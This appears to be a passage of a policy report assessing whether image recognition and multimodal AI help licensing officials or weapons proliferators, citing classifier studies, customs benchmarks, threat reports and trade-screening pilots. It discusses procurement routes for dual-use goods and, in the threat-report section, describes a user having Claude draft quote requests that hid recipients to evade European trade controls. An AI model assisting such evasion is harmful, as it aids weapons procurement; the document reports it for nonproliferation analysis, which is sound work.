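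The usual test also failed to reveal a serious flaw in the training data. Kulkarni and Di Minin trained one set of models with 705 extra pictures of things like empty cages, chairs and carpets, to keep the models from treating such objects alone as a sign of a sale. On the held-back pictures, models trained with and without the extra pictures did about equally well. On the new sets, the extra pictures raised average accuracy from 48% to 75%. That is still below the 80% that answering "not for sale" every time would have scored, although the best model reached 93%.

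Highlighting the parts of a picture that most influenced a decision showed that the models often used the surroundings, such as a cage or a human hand. Using these cues is sensible for finding captive animals, but it also led one model to classify a wild deer beside a fence as captive. A classifier of laboratory equipment could make a similar mistake by treating a white-tiled room as evidence of a safety cabinet.

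The wildlife figures can't be used to correct Withorne's 95%, because the task and the measure are different. They may also understate how much performance drops on unfamiliar pictures, since even the "new" sale pictures came from the original website. Today's multimodal models, though, were trained on far more varied pictures than either team had, so their performance may drop less. Testing this requires pictures from a source not used in training, as Kulkarni and Di Minin recommend.

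### Making pictures where few exist

For many controlled goods, there are too few photographs to train a classifier, let alone to test it on images from a separate source. One solution is to create the images. In *Computer Vision Detection of Explosive Ordnance*, Harvey and LeBrun describe doing this for a small cluster munition widely used in Ukraine, which they wanted to find in the huge quantity of images that investigators collect from social media.

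They photographed a real munition, with its explosive removed, about 200 times on a turntable and used software to turn the photographs into a three-dimensional model accurate to less than a millimetre. From it they rendered more than 10,000 training pictures, varying the light, dirt, damage and camera lens. Because the software set the munition's position in each scene, nobody had to label the pictures by hand.

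A detector trained on rendered pictures can learn the quirks of the rendering software, and it will then do misleadingly well on test pictures from the same software. The team therefore also printed physical replicas, photographed them outdoors, and tested the detector on photographs of replicas and real munitions. The detector found 2,076 of 2,099 munitions and raised 63 false alarms, for an F-score of 0.98.

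Harvey and LeBrun warn that this figure depends entirely on a test set they have not published, and that developers can too easily claim high success rates without a shared benchmark. Only 44 of the 1,449 photographs and video frames they list came from social media, where investigators would mostly use the detector.

Part of the method would carry over to dual-use goods, because it requires a real item or its design file, and manufacturers have both. Safeguards researchers have also tried synthetic images for nuclear containers. But a cluster munition has a distinctive shape and no civilian equivalent, so recognising the shape is enough to identify it. Once a munition has lost its nose and fins, what remains looks like any metal tube, and Harvey and LeBrun trained their detector to ignore it. Much industrial equipment is just as hard to identify by shape, even when it is new. Ten thousand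 rendered pictures of a distillation column would help a model recognise columns from any angle, but not tell which ones need a licence.

### What a picture leaves out

Withorne concludes that full automation is unlikely because classifiers often cannot recognise an item's material, size or context. One example in the study is a device that moves a part by very small, exact amounts. It is designed for use in space and can help in developing missiles, but looks like ordinary factory equipment.

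Control lists refer to several kinds of property, and a photograph is a poor guide to most of them.

| What a licence may depend on | What a photograph can show | What could fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Colour and finish, seldom the exact alloy | A datasheet, or a test of the item itself |
| Size and capacity | Proportions, but scale only if something of known size is in view | A nameplate or datasheet |
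| Tolerance (how closely a part or movement matches its design) | Almost nothing | A datasheet or measurement |
| Performance | Very little | A datasheet, found through the model number |
| End use | At most, the item's present surroundings | Documents and knowledge about the buyer |

A nameplate is the metal plate or sticker that shows the manufacturer's name, the model number and often the capacity. It may be the most useful part of the picture, because an AI model that has read the model number can look up the datasheet. This works for standard products, but a vessel built to order may have no public datasheet, a machine may have been modified since it left the factory, and one model number may cover versions in different materials.

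None of this reveals the end use, since a datasheet is the same for a perfume maker and a weapons programme.

#### Reading the material: ivory and bone

Researchers have most directly tested whether a model can recognise an item's material, though not with metals. Carved ivory looks much like carved bone, and in Britain selling ivory is almost entirely illegal while selling bone is generally allowed. Tamosiunas, Mozzon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated identification of ivory carvings using machine learning*, trained a model on 410 photographs to tell the two apart. The model assesses each of the object's pixels, and the software combines the results into a score from −1 (bone) to +1 (ivory). It does not classify the object as either when the score is between −0.3 and 0.3.

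On unseen pictures from Wikimedia Commons, a public image library, the model was right 59% of the time, wrong 14% of the time and uncertain 27% of the time. When the team made it choose for every picture, the best version had a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.75. It did best where the picture showed the fine cross-hatched lines characteristic of elephant ivory. Otherwise it relied heavily on lighting, and tended to classify dark pictures as ivory and bright ones as bone. Nobody has yet asked a human expert to classify the same pictures, so we don't know how much of the difficulty comes from the model and how much from the photographs.

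An earlier result supports the same conclusion. *Detection of trade in products derived from threatened species using machine learning* (Kulkarni, Wu and Di Minin, 2025) reports accuracies of 93.5% for tiger products and 90.2% for pangolin products, but only 71.1% for elephant products, which include ivory.

Ivory is probably easier to identify from a picture than most controlled equipment. Its grain is visible in a good photograph, while two corrosion-resistant alloys may look identical. To identify ivory definitively, specialists examine the object itself under a microscope or with a spectrometer, which identifies materials by how they absorb light. Similarly, an official who needs to know what alloy a column is made of would have to test the metal or rely on the paperwork.

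Tamosiunas and colleagues explain that some sellers describe ivory as "cow bone" to get past a marketplace's keyword filter, then post sharp photographs so that buyers can see what it really is. In such cases the picture is better evidence than the text. If the description in an equipment listing didn't match a legible nameplate in the photograph, the listing would also be worth a closer look, even if neither proved that the item was controlled.

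### Customs codes with and without pictures

Multimodal models can use both kinds of evidence at once. The most informative recent test of how much the picture adds concerns customs codes, which determine the duty on imported goods. Choosing a customs code is similar to choosing an export-control code, because both require working out what a product is and then applying a long and intricate set of rules.

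Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *HSCodeComp*, had tariff specialists assign a ten-digit code to each of 632 products from a large online marketplace. They then gave leading AI models, which could search the web, each product's title, category and listed attributes, such as material. They tested each model with and without the product photograph, a comparison that the virology benchmarks in the previous section lack.

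| Model | Correct without the picture | Correct with the picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.7% | 46.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.7% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.5% | 34.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 22.3% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that pictures help. With pictures, GPT-5 got about 26 more products right, but the other three models' results barely changed. Where pictures made a difference, they showed materials or surface features that the seller's text had left out. This is consistent with the ivory result, because many tariff codes only require telling plastic from metal, while classification under a control list may depend on which metal it is.

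Experienced human specialists score 95% on this task, about twice the best model's score. The models usually got the broad category right but made mistakes in the finer divisions. When given pictures, GPT-5 chose the correct two-digit chapter for 82% of products and the correct six-digit subheading for 62%.

These are 2025 models, and later ones have improved, but the only newer result on the same products uses text alone. In *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026), Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, a team that includes Chinese customs officials, describe a system that got 64.2% of the six-digit codes right. The right code was among its top three suggestions 78.3% of the time. In a fixed sequence, the system extracts attributes such as material and function from the description, retrieves about forty possible headings, narrows them to three by applying the tariff's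 legal notes, and then picks a subheading.

The true figure may be higher. The team examined the 226 products on which its system disagreed with the benchmark and found preliminary signs that a fair number of the official answers were wrong. But Yang and colleagues had asked another specialist to relabel a tenth of the products, and that specialist disagreed with only 2% of the labels. Either way, experts can disagree about the correct code for an ordinary consumer product even when they have its description.

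Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues also explain why knowing what a product is may not be enough to find its code. The code can depend on the product's material, its form, its function, which component gives it its character, and whether it counts as a part or a whole, and rules determine which of these takes priority. The thin plastic thread used in some 3D printers, for example, belongs under plastic filaments, not under the particular plastic it is made of. On their own, language models tend to classify by one factor, usually the material, and write a fluent justification that ignores the rule giving priority to another, an error that a better camera would not fix.

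### The 2026 test on export controls

*Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* (2026), a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, tests a multimodal model on export-control classification. "Commodity classification" means deciding which entry on the US control list covers an item, if any does. The institute gave Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since overtaken, a handful of questions and a tool for looking up federal regulations.

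The model correctly identified an Nvidia Vera Rubin board, hardware for running AI systems, from a photograph alone. In another question, it identified a controlled chip-making machine from its name and model number, despite the researcher's typo in the number. It also combined rules from different parts of the regulations and converted units correctly.

The Nvidia result is an advance on Withorne's classifiers, which could at best have returned "none of these". The model identified a specific product, and the specifications of specific products are often public, so a picture can lead to them just as a legible nameplate would. But the new Nvidia board was a very favourable case, because it has a distinctive layout and many published photographs. The goods that weapons programmes seek are often obscure, and many look like similar goods that aren't controlled, much like the nearly identical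 screws in Govindappa's benchmark of industrial parts.

A few correct answers are also very weak evidence of how often a model fails. If its error rate is *e*, the chance that it answers *n* questions in a row correctly is (1 − *e*)^*n*. A model that is wrong 45% of the time would still answer five in a row correctly about once in twenty attempts, since 0.55^5 ≈ 0.05. Ruling out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 correct answers in a row. The questions would also have to be a fair sample of the items that officials receive, but the institute chose its examples to find out whether the model could do the task at all.

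The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy makes the same point and calls for a proper benchmark. It noticed that the model sometimes relied on hints in short descriptions, which can give the answer away by mentioning exactly the properties in a control entry. In real applications, those properties appear deep in datasheets and end-use letters, so the institute wants tests to include such documents. It also wants tests to focus on rare and ambiguous items, because officials settled the classification of common ones long ago.

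#### Does checking the answer save any work?

The institute also argues that even a quite good model saves no labour if a person has to check its answers. Checking a classification takes as much effort as producing one, because the official has to read the same documents and rules. The institute holds that no classification errors are acceptable, so a person must check the answers unless the model makes no mistakes. It concludes that a model must be at least as reliable as a human licensing officer to be useful.

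The conclusion is more lenient than the premise, as human officers make mistakes too. The crux, though, is the cost of checking, which the institute asserts and did not measure. Let *c* be the time needed to check an answer, as a fraction of the time needed to classify the item from scratch, and let *a* be the share of the model's answers that are right. If the official catches every error and redoes those items, the average work per item is

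*c* + (1 − *a*)

and the model saves time only if *c* is less than *a*. With *c* = 1, as the institute assumes, it never does. If checking took half as long and the model were right 64% of the time, the work would fall to 0.86 of what it was, a saving of 14%.

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues designed their system partly to make checking quicker. It quotes the legal notes behind each step so that an official can inspect the steps one by one, which should make a misread note quicker to find. The quotations help less with the typical error they describe, where the model overlooks a rule, because that rule won't be quoted and the official has to know to look for it. Checking may well be quick when the official has the item's nameplate and datasheet. But if the item is an unmarked steel vessel in a photograph, the official would first have to find out what it is made of, and the model's answer would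 save almost no time.

The argument is strongest for formal classifications, where every answer has legal consequences. It is weaker when officials use a model to decide what to look at first. An official who has a model pick 200 listings out of 10,000 has to check only those 200, but will never see anything it missed among the other 9,800.

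## Could image recognition help a proliferator find components?

Image recognition suits a buyer's task better than a licensing officer's. The officer has to work out which legal entry covers an item, while the buyer only has to know its name, whether it would do the job and who sells it. A model that can't tell one alloy from another may still be able to name a machine and find a seller.

Nobody appears to have tested whether image recognition helps people find weapons-related components faster or more reliably. Indirect evidence suggests that it could save time for some buyers, mainly those who know the trade but not the particular item. It also suggests that finding something to buy was often the easy part of procurement long before these tools existed.

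### What a picture could add

Someone may have a photograph of a part but be unable to search for it because they don't know its name. Technical names are hard to guess from appearance, and people who use a machine every day often call it something else. The buyer may also not read the manufacturer's language. Visual search doesn't require a name, and it can return a Korean product page as readily as an English one.

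A multimodal model can add text to visual search. It can suggest a name for the object, translate it, explain what the object does and compare a datasheet with the buyer's needs. It can also propose a different product that does the same job, which visual search does badly when the substitute looks different. Manufacturers and parts dealers already pay for visual search even though they have catalogues and trained staff, presumably because it saves them time.

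A proliferator might also value the privacy of an image search. An engineer or sales office asked to identify a part may wonder what it is for and tell someone. With a search engine, the buyer doesn't have to explain the request, though the company running it may keep a record. If the best alternative is to ask a knowledgeable person who might talk, part of the uplift is a lower risk of discovery, which a test of speed or accuracy would not measure.

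Pictures may also lead buyers to goods with misleading descriptions. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the Australian broadcaster ABC obtained private sales catalogues for drones described as able to lock on to people, buildings and vehicles. Some of the catalogues used the words "cruise missiles", according to Williams, in *Alibaba drone listings expose a combat-drone grey market*. On Alibaba, a large Chinese trading platform, the sellers had listed the same aircraft as pesticide sprayers or survey aircraft. Searching with a photograph of the aircraft might have found these listings, which a search for a military term would probably have missed.

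This is the best real example of a gap that image search could fill, but it concerns conventional arms, and a drone has a much more distinctive shape than most dual-use equipment. The journalists also identified the aircraft from the sellers' catalogues, which a serious customer could presumably have obtained too.

### What ordinary search already found

A buyer without image recognition has many other ways to find equipment. Catalogues show product names beside the photographs, software can translate foreign pages, and sales staff routinely help customers choose the right model. Brokers find equipment for a fee. An established weapons programme also employs engineers who have used such equipment for years and know who makes it.

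The most concrete evidence on this baseline comes from Project Alpha, a research group at King's College London that studied illicit trade and the controls meant to stop it. The group started in 2011 with government funding, according to the archive entry *Project Alpha* (2022). It closed in early 2020, when Ian Stewart moved to the James Martin Center. Stewart later wrote the framework of five pathways for language models.

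In 2014 Project Alpha bought a controlled pressure sensor on eBay (*Procurement of pressure transducer via eBay from China*, 2014). Sensors of this kind can help run uranium enrichment centrifuges, and Iran's nuclear programme had illicitly obtained thousands of them since the early 2000s. The seller, a distributor in China, did not ask who would use the sensor. Project Alpha inferred that the seller had not applied for an export licence either.

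The group also found sellers that governments had already named in public. In April 2014 the US government identified a company as a front for a trader who had sold more than $10 million of prohibited goods to Iran's missile programme. Five months later, according to Project Alpha's *The great takedown* (2014), the company was still on Alibaba with the platform's "Gold Supplier" verification. Alibaba removed the company after the group reported it, as it had done with five other sanctioned companies. But that November the company was advertising on at least fifteen other Chinese trading sites. The following June, Project Alpha's *Internet-trading platforms and proliferation* (2015) again reported the trader's adverts on at least fifteen sites.

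Zilinskas and Mauger (2015) found similar results for biological equipment in *Biotechnology E-commerce*, a study funded by the British foreign ministry. They searched eight categories for equipment of the grade on the Australia Group's control list and found offers in at least seven, though in varying quantities. They focused on sellers willing to export from countries outside the group, and concluded that these sellers were a significant challenge to efforts to intercept equipment for biological weapons.

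These findings are more than ten years old and can't show what is on sale today, and platforms may have improved since. But because the findings predate multimodal models, they show what people could find without them. If a sanctioned seller advertises under a name that the US government has published, a buyer can search for that name and doesn't need a photograph.

The marketplace studies are poor evidence about buyers who don't know what to look for, because the people searching were specialists. They knew which goods were sensitive, what the goods were called and, in Zilinskas and Mauger's case, which technical grade to look for. A recognition tool would give much of that knowledge to a buyer who lacked it. The studies are still good evidence that a knowledgeable buyer would gain little from such a tool.

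### What happens after the buyer finds the item

A buyer who finds a product page still has to find a seller who will deal with them, obtain a licence (unless the seller ignores the requirement), get the payment through and receive the shipment. The item then has to match the advert, and someone has to know how to use it.

Willing sellers exist. One drone seller told the ABC that once a customer has bought its product, "what they use it for has nothing to do with us". Payment and shipping also involve other companies, which have more to lose. Project Alpha's *Weapons of mass e-commerce* (2014) notes that banks, insurers and shipping firms commonly check the parties to a deal against lists of sanctioned people and companies. It also mentions 7,600 kilograms of carbon fibre that authorities intercepted on its way to Iran in breach of UN sanctions. Whoever ordered it had already identified the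 material and found a supplier, but didn't receive that shipment.

These obstacles shouldn't be exaggerated, because nobody appears to have stopped Project Alpha's order for a sensor at any step. But that order was for a single small instrument, and the buyer was a British university group under no sanctions. A programme that needs thousands of sensors has to repeat the purchase many times or place an order large enough to attract attention, and a sanctioned buyer also has to hide who is paying. The purchase therefore shows that a small order can pass without questions, but not that a weapons programme could fill its needs this way.

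Quality is a less obvious problem, because the seller may not ship the item shown in the advert. A secret programme that receives a faulty machine can't safely return it or call the manufacturer's service engineer, as an ordinary factory would. Visual search could make this worse, because a buyer who can't recognise the item will struggle to notice that the nearest match is the wrong one.

Even the right equipment is of little use to someone who lacks the skill to run it. In a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, most novices failed even though everything they needed was in stock.

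### Novices, brokers and state programmes

Novices have the most to gain from a tool that identifies equipment, because they are the most likely not to know what it is called. But they also have to know which picture to start from. A photograph of a laboratory may show twenty pieces of equipment, and naming all twenty correctly does not show which ones a given process needs. A multimodal model might answer that question too, but it would then be giving technical advice, with the errors that novices in the trials failed to catch. In the DNA task of Hong's trial, novices with models chose their materials sooner but no more accurately.

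A procurement broker is in a much stronger position. Brokers know how to ask for a quote, arrange freight and fill in forms, and many have suppliers they can call, but they may lack technical knowledge of an unfamiliar item. If a customer sent a photograph of a worn part with no model number, the broker might have to pay an engineer or ring round dealers to identify it. A tool that suggests the name in a minute would save that time, and the broker would know how to act on the answer. Some brokers, like those in the network of the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan, had technical knowledge and would have gained less.

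State programmes have engineers, and they usually have drawings or specifications for what they want to buy. They might still want to identify a part inside someone else's equipment, or replace one that its maker no longer sells them, but a state has better ways to do this than working from a photograph. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on people who abused its Claude models, describes a hacking group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. The group stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart. It recovered the list of hardware components and the suppliers the product depended on, which is far more than a photograph of the drone would have revealed.

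The people whom image recognition helps most to identify components may not be the people it helps most overall, because the overall gain is the gain at identification multiplied by the chance of completing the later steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool raises a novice's chance of identifying the right item by 50 percentage points, but the novice has only a 1% chance of completing the later steps. The overall gain is half a percentage point. A broker working for a competent programme might gain only 10 points at identification but have a 20% chance of completing the later steps, for an overall gain of 2 points. A state programme might have a 40% chance of completing them, but if its engineers already recognise nearly everything, the tool might add only 1 point at identification and 0.4 points overall.

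The ranking depends on numbers that nobody has measured. If most novices could complete the remaining steps, they would rank far ahead. So the case for worrying about novices depends more on how hard those steps are than on how good the recognition tool is.

### What experts expect

The survey by Bajema and Zarka is useful here because they asked about acquisition separately from research, production and delivery. It is part of a year-long study sponsored by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation released the paper, dated September 2025, in January 2026.

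The team began with a literature review and interviews, then sent specialists a survey of about 150 questions. Some questions asked how far they agreed with a statement, and others were open-ended. Respondents were directed to the subjects they knew and could skip questions. For most core questions, 20 to 42 people answered on nuclear weapons, 29 to 53 on biological weapons and 17 to 34 on chemical weapons. Workshop participants then examined the findings and tried to imagine plausible near-term scenarios.

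The experts expected AI to help with acquisition in different ways for each kind of weapon:

- For chemical weapons, the paper counts acquisition among the stages where AI is most valuable. AI may help a buyer to find suppliers and source equipment more efficiently, and people with some background in chemistry would benefit most.
- For biological weapons, AI can help less experienced people to work out which materials and equipment they need and where to get them. Suppliers' checks on their customers and the need for hands-on skill limit the benefit.
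- For nuclear weapons, AI may help with covert sourcing and with finding weak points in supply chains. It can't supply weapons-usable uranium or plutonium, which remains the fundamental obstacle.

Across all three, the paper concludes that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". It speeds up people who already have expertise and money more than it helps beginners catch up. Many of the experts thought that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably couldn't act on the answers.

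The paper is less consistent about who gains most. Its main text gives the advantage to states with strong technical expertise, especially if they build their own models on secret data. But its tables on biological and chemical weapons give the greatest benefit to people with intermediate expertise, such as scientists who know their field but not how to make a weapon. This second group seems more likely to gain most from image recognition, because custom models and secret data don't help much in finding a commercial product that anyone can look up.

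The experts also criticised the common assumption in risk assessments that proliferators are unusually inventive. In their view, most groups and many states stick to methods they know work. That is a reasonable argument against expecting a proliferator to build an AI system for weapons design. It is a much weaker argument against expecting one to use visual search, which is hardly an innovation for someone who already uses it for shopping.

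#### How much weight the survey can bear

The study covers AI in general. Its published findings don't separate image recognition from text generation, translation or automated searching, and most of the uses it lists under acquisition involve information and deception. Its conclusion therefore can't be used to estimate how much image recognition alone would help a proliferator.

The number of respondents is also small. If 17 people answer a chemical question, two of them changing their minds would move the result by about 12 percentage points. The published overview mostly describes agreement with phrases such as "most respondents" rather than percentages, so readers can't tell a narrow majority from near-unanimity.

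Shared assumptions are probably a bigger problem than sample size. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries, and the team deliberately favoured experts who advise or support governments. These experts know more than most people about how past programmes bought things, but they have also read the same cases, so a larger survey of the same community would repeat any mistake they share. The team turned to experts because there were few historical cases and little data, which also left the experts little to check their judgement against. Such judgements can be wrong, as the forecasts for Hong's trial were.

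The survey is also getting old. When the experts answered, models were weaker than today's, particularly at long tasks without supervision. Bajema and Zarka expected the situation to change over five to ten years as models improved and were combined with other technologies.

### Has anyone been caught doing it?

The developers' public threat reports from 2025 and 2026 do not appear to describe anyone using image recognition to buy weapons components. The closest example is a procurement case in Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026.

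The user said they were a procurement manager at a design bureau in Moscow. Anthropic thinks the user was buying goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers, although it couldn't confirm the final customer for every order. The user had Claude look for intermediaries in other countries and draft requests for quotes, in three languages, that hid who would receive the goods. Claude also wrote briefings for the user's director that openly described the purpose as avoiding European trade controls.

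The user also connected Claude to software that operates a web browser, and used the two to collect prices from online marketplaces, with links for about 40 items per tender, and to keep the purchasing records up to date. Anthropic says this automated work that would have taken a procurement clerk a great deal of time.

Anthropic filed this case under conventional weapons, and its account doesn't mention image recognition. The case fits the experts' verdict well. The user was a professional with customers and an employer, and seems to have known what to buy. Claude sped up searching, writing and record-keeping at the stages where a proliferator has to find a seller and look legitimate. On this evidence, a general AI model's ability to handle text matters more to a buyer than its ability to recognise equipment.

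Another case in the report comes closer to identifying a component. A user in China, who claimed to edit an internal defence intelligence publication, wanted to know which microwave-generating device a foreign weapon contained and who supplied it, partly in order to reverse-engineer the weapon. The user worked through public sources with Claude and assigned probabilities to the candidates. Photographs might help with this kind of problem, but Anthropic doesn't mention any being used, and the weapon was a conventional one for shooting down drones.

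The report's weapons cases do include image recognition, but for selecting targets rather than finding parts. A small group in Russia trained a classifier on footage from the war in Ukraine to distinguish enemy from friendly targets for a drone swarm.

Other developers have mostly reported other kinds of misuse. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) cover scams, the targeting of individuals and covert influence operations. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes propaganda campaigns in the company's October report. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers hacking. In November 2025, the group described how government-backed hackers from North Korea, Iran and China used Google's Gemini models. North Korea and Iran have both bought goods abroad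 for missile and nuclear programmes, but the misuse Google described was again hacking.

#### What the absence can show

The value of an absence depends on how likely a case would have been to come to light. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that proliferators have used image recognition to find parts. If developers would have discovered and published such use only one time in ten, the lack of a report should lower that to

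(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%

which is hardly a change. If they would have published it eight times in ten, the figure would fall to about 17%.

The true chance of discovery is probably closer to one in ten, or lower. Anthropic explains that procurement is particularly hard to spot because each request looks mundane on its own. A photograph of a pump with the question "what is this?" would look very ordinary. Anthropic's report also presents only the most notable and novel cases it found. A buyer could also use visual search on a shopping site or search engine, which the threat reports on chatbots don't cover, or run a model on a private computer, where its developer can't observe it.

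Developers may not know which equipment is sensitive, either. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, a report from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation that draws on meetings and consultations in 2025, recommends regular channels of communication between AI developers and nuclear security specialists. A developer without such contacts could easily miss that a picture shows a sensitive component.

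OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives another reason why image recognition might leave little trace. It found that the people OpenAI caught had mostly added AI to their existing ways of working rather than building new ones around it. A broker doing the same might upload one photograph in the middle of a long purchase and handle everything else by email and telephone. Even an AI developer who uncovered the purchase might not think the photograph worth mentioning.

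All of this concerns what developers have published. Customs and intelligence agencies are better placed to find a case of a proliferator using image recognition to look for components, because they can seize a buyer's computer and read the search history, but they keep much of what they learn secret.

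## Does it help authorities flag risky sales and shipments?

Software that screens trade records has helped analysts find companies that the US government later placed under export restrictions, but it used no images. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether image recognition finds illicit sales of weapons-related goods that a text search would miss. It probably would find some, mainly where a seller's description is vague or false. It is much less clear whether officials could tell those cases from false alarms.

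### A screening system, step by step

An agency that wants to monitor an online marketplace for equipment sought by weapons programmes must first collect the listings. Lee, Arno and Salisbury (2017) explored a semi-automated way of doing this in *Searching for Illicit Dual Use Items in Online Marketplaces*. They concluded that large-scale collection needs only off-the-shelf open-source software and basic programming skills, but that the resulting data are generally poor. They expected machine learning to improve the collection. Their published summary does not mention image recognition and gives no count of illicit sales found, so the study is evidence that an agency can gather listings but does not show that it can identify the illicit ones.

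Online listings usually include photographs. A system for tracking the wildlife trade, described in NYU Tandon's *Tracking Wildlife Trafficking in the Age of Online Marketplaces*, stores them with each listing's title, description, price and seller. The customs declaration fields that Nelson proposes to use, such as weight, value, customs code and destination, don't include a picture. An agency screening declarations therefore has no images for a model to analyze until someone opens or scans the crate.

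The next step is to recognise the item. Running a large model on every listing would be expensive, so the wildlife researchers have a language model label some of the data, then use those labels to train small classifiers to run on the rest. An agency could do the same for laboratory equipment. A photograph helps most when the listing's title is vague, such as "used machine, good condition", or is in a language the keyword list doesn't cover. It adds little when the title already gives the manufacturer and model number. The limits Withorne found, such as material and size, still apply, and the 2026 test of export-control classification was too small to show how often newer models overcome them.

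The system then compares the picture with the description. The picture can reveal what the text doesn't, such as that a listing for a "water tank" shows a chemical reactor. The drones listed as pesticide sprayers on Alibaba are a real example of the kind of mismatch to look for. But many mismatches are innocent, because dealers reuse stock photographs, copy pictures from other dealers or use one picture for a whole range of products. A mismatch is a reason to look again, but how strong a reason depends on how common these practices are, which nobody seems to have measured for industrial equipment.

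The system also has to check whether the seller is on a sanctions list, who owns the seller and, for a shipment, who will receive the goods. This work depends almost entirely on names, addresses and past trade. Visual search might occasionally help, for instance if a trader banned under one company name posts the same warehouse photographs under another. This use is plausible but untested.

Finally, the system combines its findings into a risk score and passes the highest-scoring cases to a person. The photograph is useful here even without recognition software, since an experienced official may quickly see that the "reactor" is a brewing vat.

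### Finding companies in trade records

The best published results come from a two-year pilot by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) describes three methods, all of which used bills of lading, the shipping records that name a cargo's sender and recipient.

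| Method | Data | Published result | Images used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts trace shared suppliers | 36,000 shipments to and from Pakistan | 3,080 new companies of concern, at least 6 later added to a US control list | No |
| Model finds shipments by known companies | Trade records with inconsistent company names | Up to twice as many such shipments found, about 12,000 of them new, and 200 analyst hours saved | No |
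| Model finds unusual shipments | 4.3 million rows of trade data | 50 new leads, at least 4 companies later added to the US list | No |

The supplier method began with 55 organisations in Pakistan that the US or Japanese government had identified as buying for the country's nuclear programme. C4ADS listed every foreign company that had sold to them, then every other company in Pakistan that had bought from those sellers. The resulting list of 3,080 names was too long to investigate in full, so the analysts ranked the companies by their place in the network and investigated the riskiest. The work was slow and required expertise in both export controls and investigation, so the team turned to machine learning.

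Its simpler model dealt with the different ways trade records might spell a company's name, some of which an ordinary name search misses. The team trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees that each sort the records by different features. These features included addresses, goods and trading partners as well as names. The training method, called positive-unlabelled learning, treats the known companies' shipments as positive examples without assuming that all the others are harmless.

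In one weekly batch of 6,179 shipments, the model flagged 46. Analysts reviewed them in about an hour and rejected two as false positives. They also found shipments by known companies that manual screening had missed. When they followed up several flagged shipments on one vessel, they found other worrying cargo on board and sent out a report within two days of the vessel's arrival. The precision, 44 out of 46, is high, but it measures how well the model matched shipments to companies already on a list, not whether the shipments were illegal.

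The model for finding new companies was an autoencoder. This kind of network squeezes each record into a shorter code and then tries to rebuild the original from it. If *x* is the original record, written as a list of numbers, and *x̂* is the rebuilt one, a common measure of the error is

error = Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ)²

The team trained the network on all shipments except those by companies with reported links to the weapons programme, so it should rebuild ordinary trade well and unfamiliar trade badly. Analysts then examined shipments by unknown companies that the network rebuilt as badly as those by the known high-risk companies. One lead was a company about half an hour from an enrichment facility, with no trace online or in corporate registries. The supplier method had missed this company because it had no recorded trade with anyone already under suspicion. The US government later acted against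 two of the company's foreign suppliers.

The method's training data included any undiscovered front companies as examples of normal trade, which is a weakness. An unusual shipment may also be legitimate.

#### Reading the headline numbers

The pilot's summary says its approaches identified at least ten companies that the United States later added to its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. Analysts found six of the ten by tracing suppliers before the machine-learning work, and the autoencoder found only four. The summary also says the pilot found twice as many "potentially high-risk entities" as earlier manual efforts. But the detailed results show that thePilot doubled the number of shipments found for companies already known, and Arterburn and colleagues acknowledge that the model behind this increase is poor at finding new companies.

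If all four listed companies were among the 50 leads, at least 8% of the leads were good, which is still a respectable yield. The true share could be much higher, since governments don't list every company they suspect. But the government may have been investigating some of these companies anyway, and nobody knows how many front companies the model missed. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, said in Physics Today's *New tools are proposed to prevent nuclear proliferation* (2021) that the pilot had shown machine learning was useful in "certain limited cases". He doubted that the benefits clearly outweighed the costs, and warned that proliferators who knew about the technique could change their behaviour to avoid it.

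These gains aren't evidence for image recognition. The models relied on information about companies' suppliers, locations and other imports, and a photograph of a lathe doesn't show that its buyer shares a supplier with a sanctioned company.

The pilot found that screening by product category alone had "little utility" for finding new companies of concern, because the categories were too broad to isolate nuclear-related goods. An image classifier also sorts goods into categories, so it may run into the same problem. The best argument for trying a classifier is that a good photograph can sometimes be more specific than a customs code, but it would still show only the product and not the buyer.

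### Predicting what a declaration leaves out

Christopher Nelson, who had worked as a trade analyst for the IAEA and the US Commerce Department, proposed a different use of random forests. Nelson, in *Machine learning for detection of trade in strategic goods* (2020), wanted to find shipments that resemble controlled goods but whose exporters have not declared them as such. The method has five steps:

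1. Choose one controlled item, such as a particular high-strength steel, and gather past shipments that exporters declared under its control-list number.
2. See which customs codes the exporters used, and drop the rare ones. With a cut-off of 10%, for example, a code that appears in 11% of the shipments stays and one that appears in 7% goes.
3. Gather the uncontrolled shipments that used the same customs codes over the same period.
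4. Create extra examples of the controlled shipments, which are much rarer, so that the model has enough to learn from.
5. Train a random forest on features such as quantity, weight, value and destination, and test it on shipments held back from training.

The extra examples come from a technique called SMOTE, which invents shipments that lie between two similar real ones. If the real ones are *a* and *b*, the new one is

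*a* + λ(*b* − *a*)

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. From a 10 kg shipment worth $4,000 and a 20 kg shipment worth $9,000, a λ of 0.4 gives a 14 kg shipment worth $6,000.

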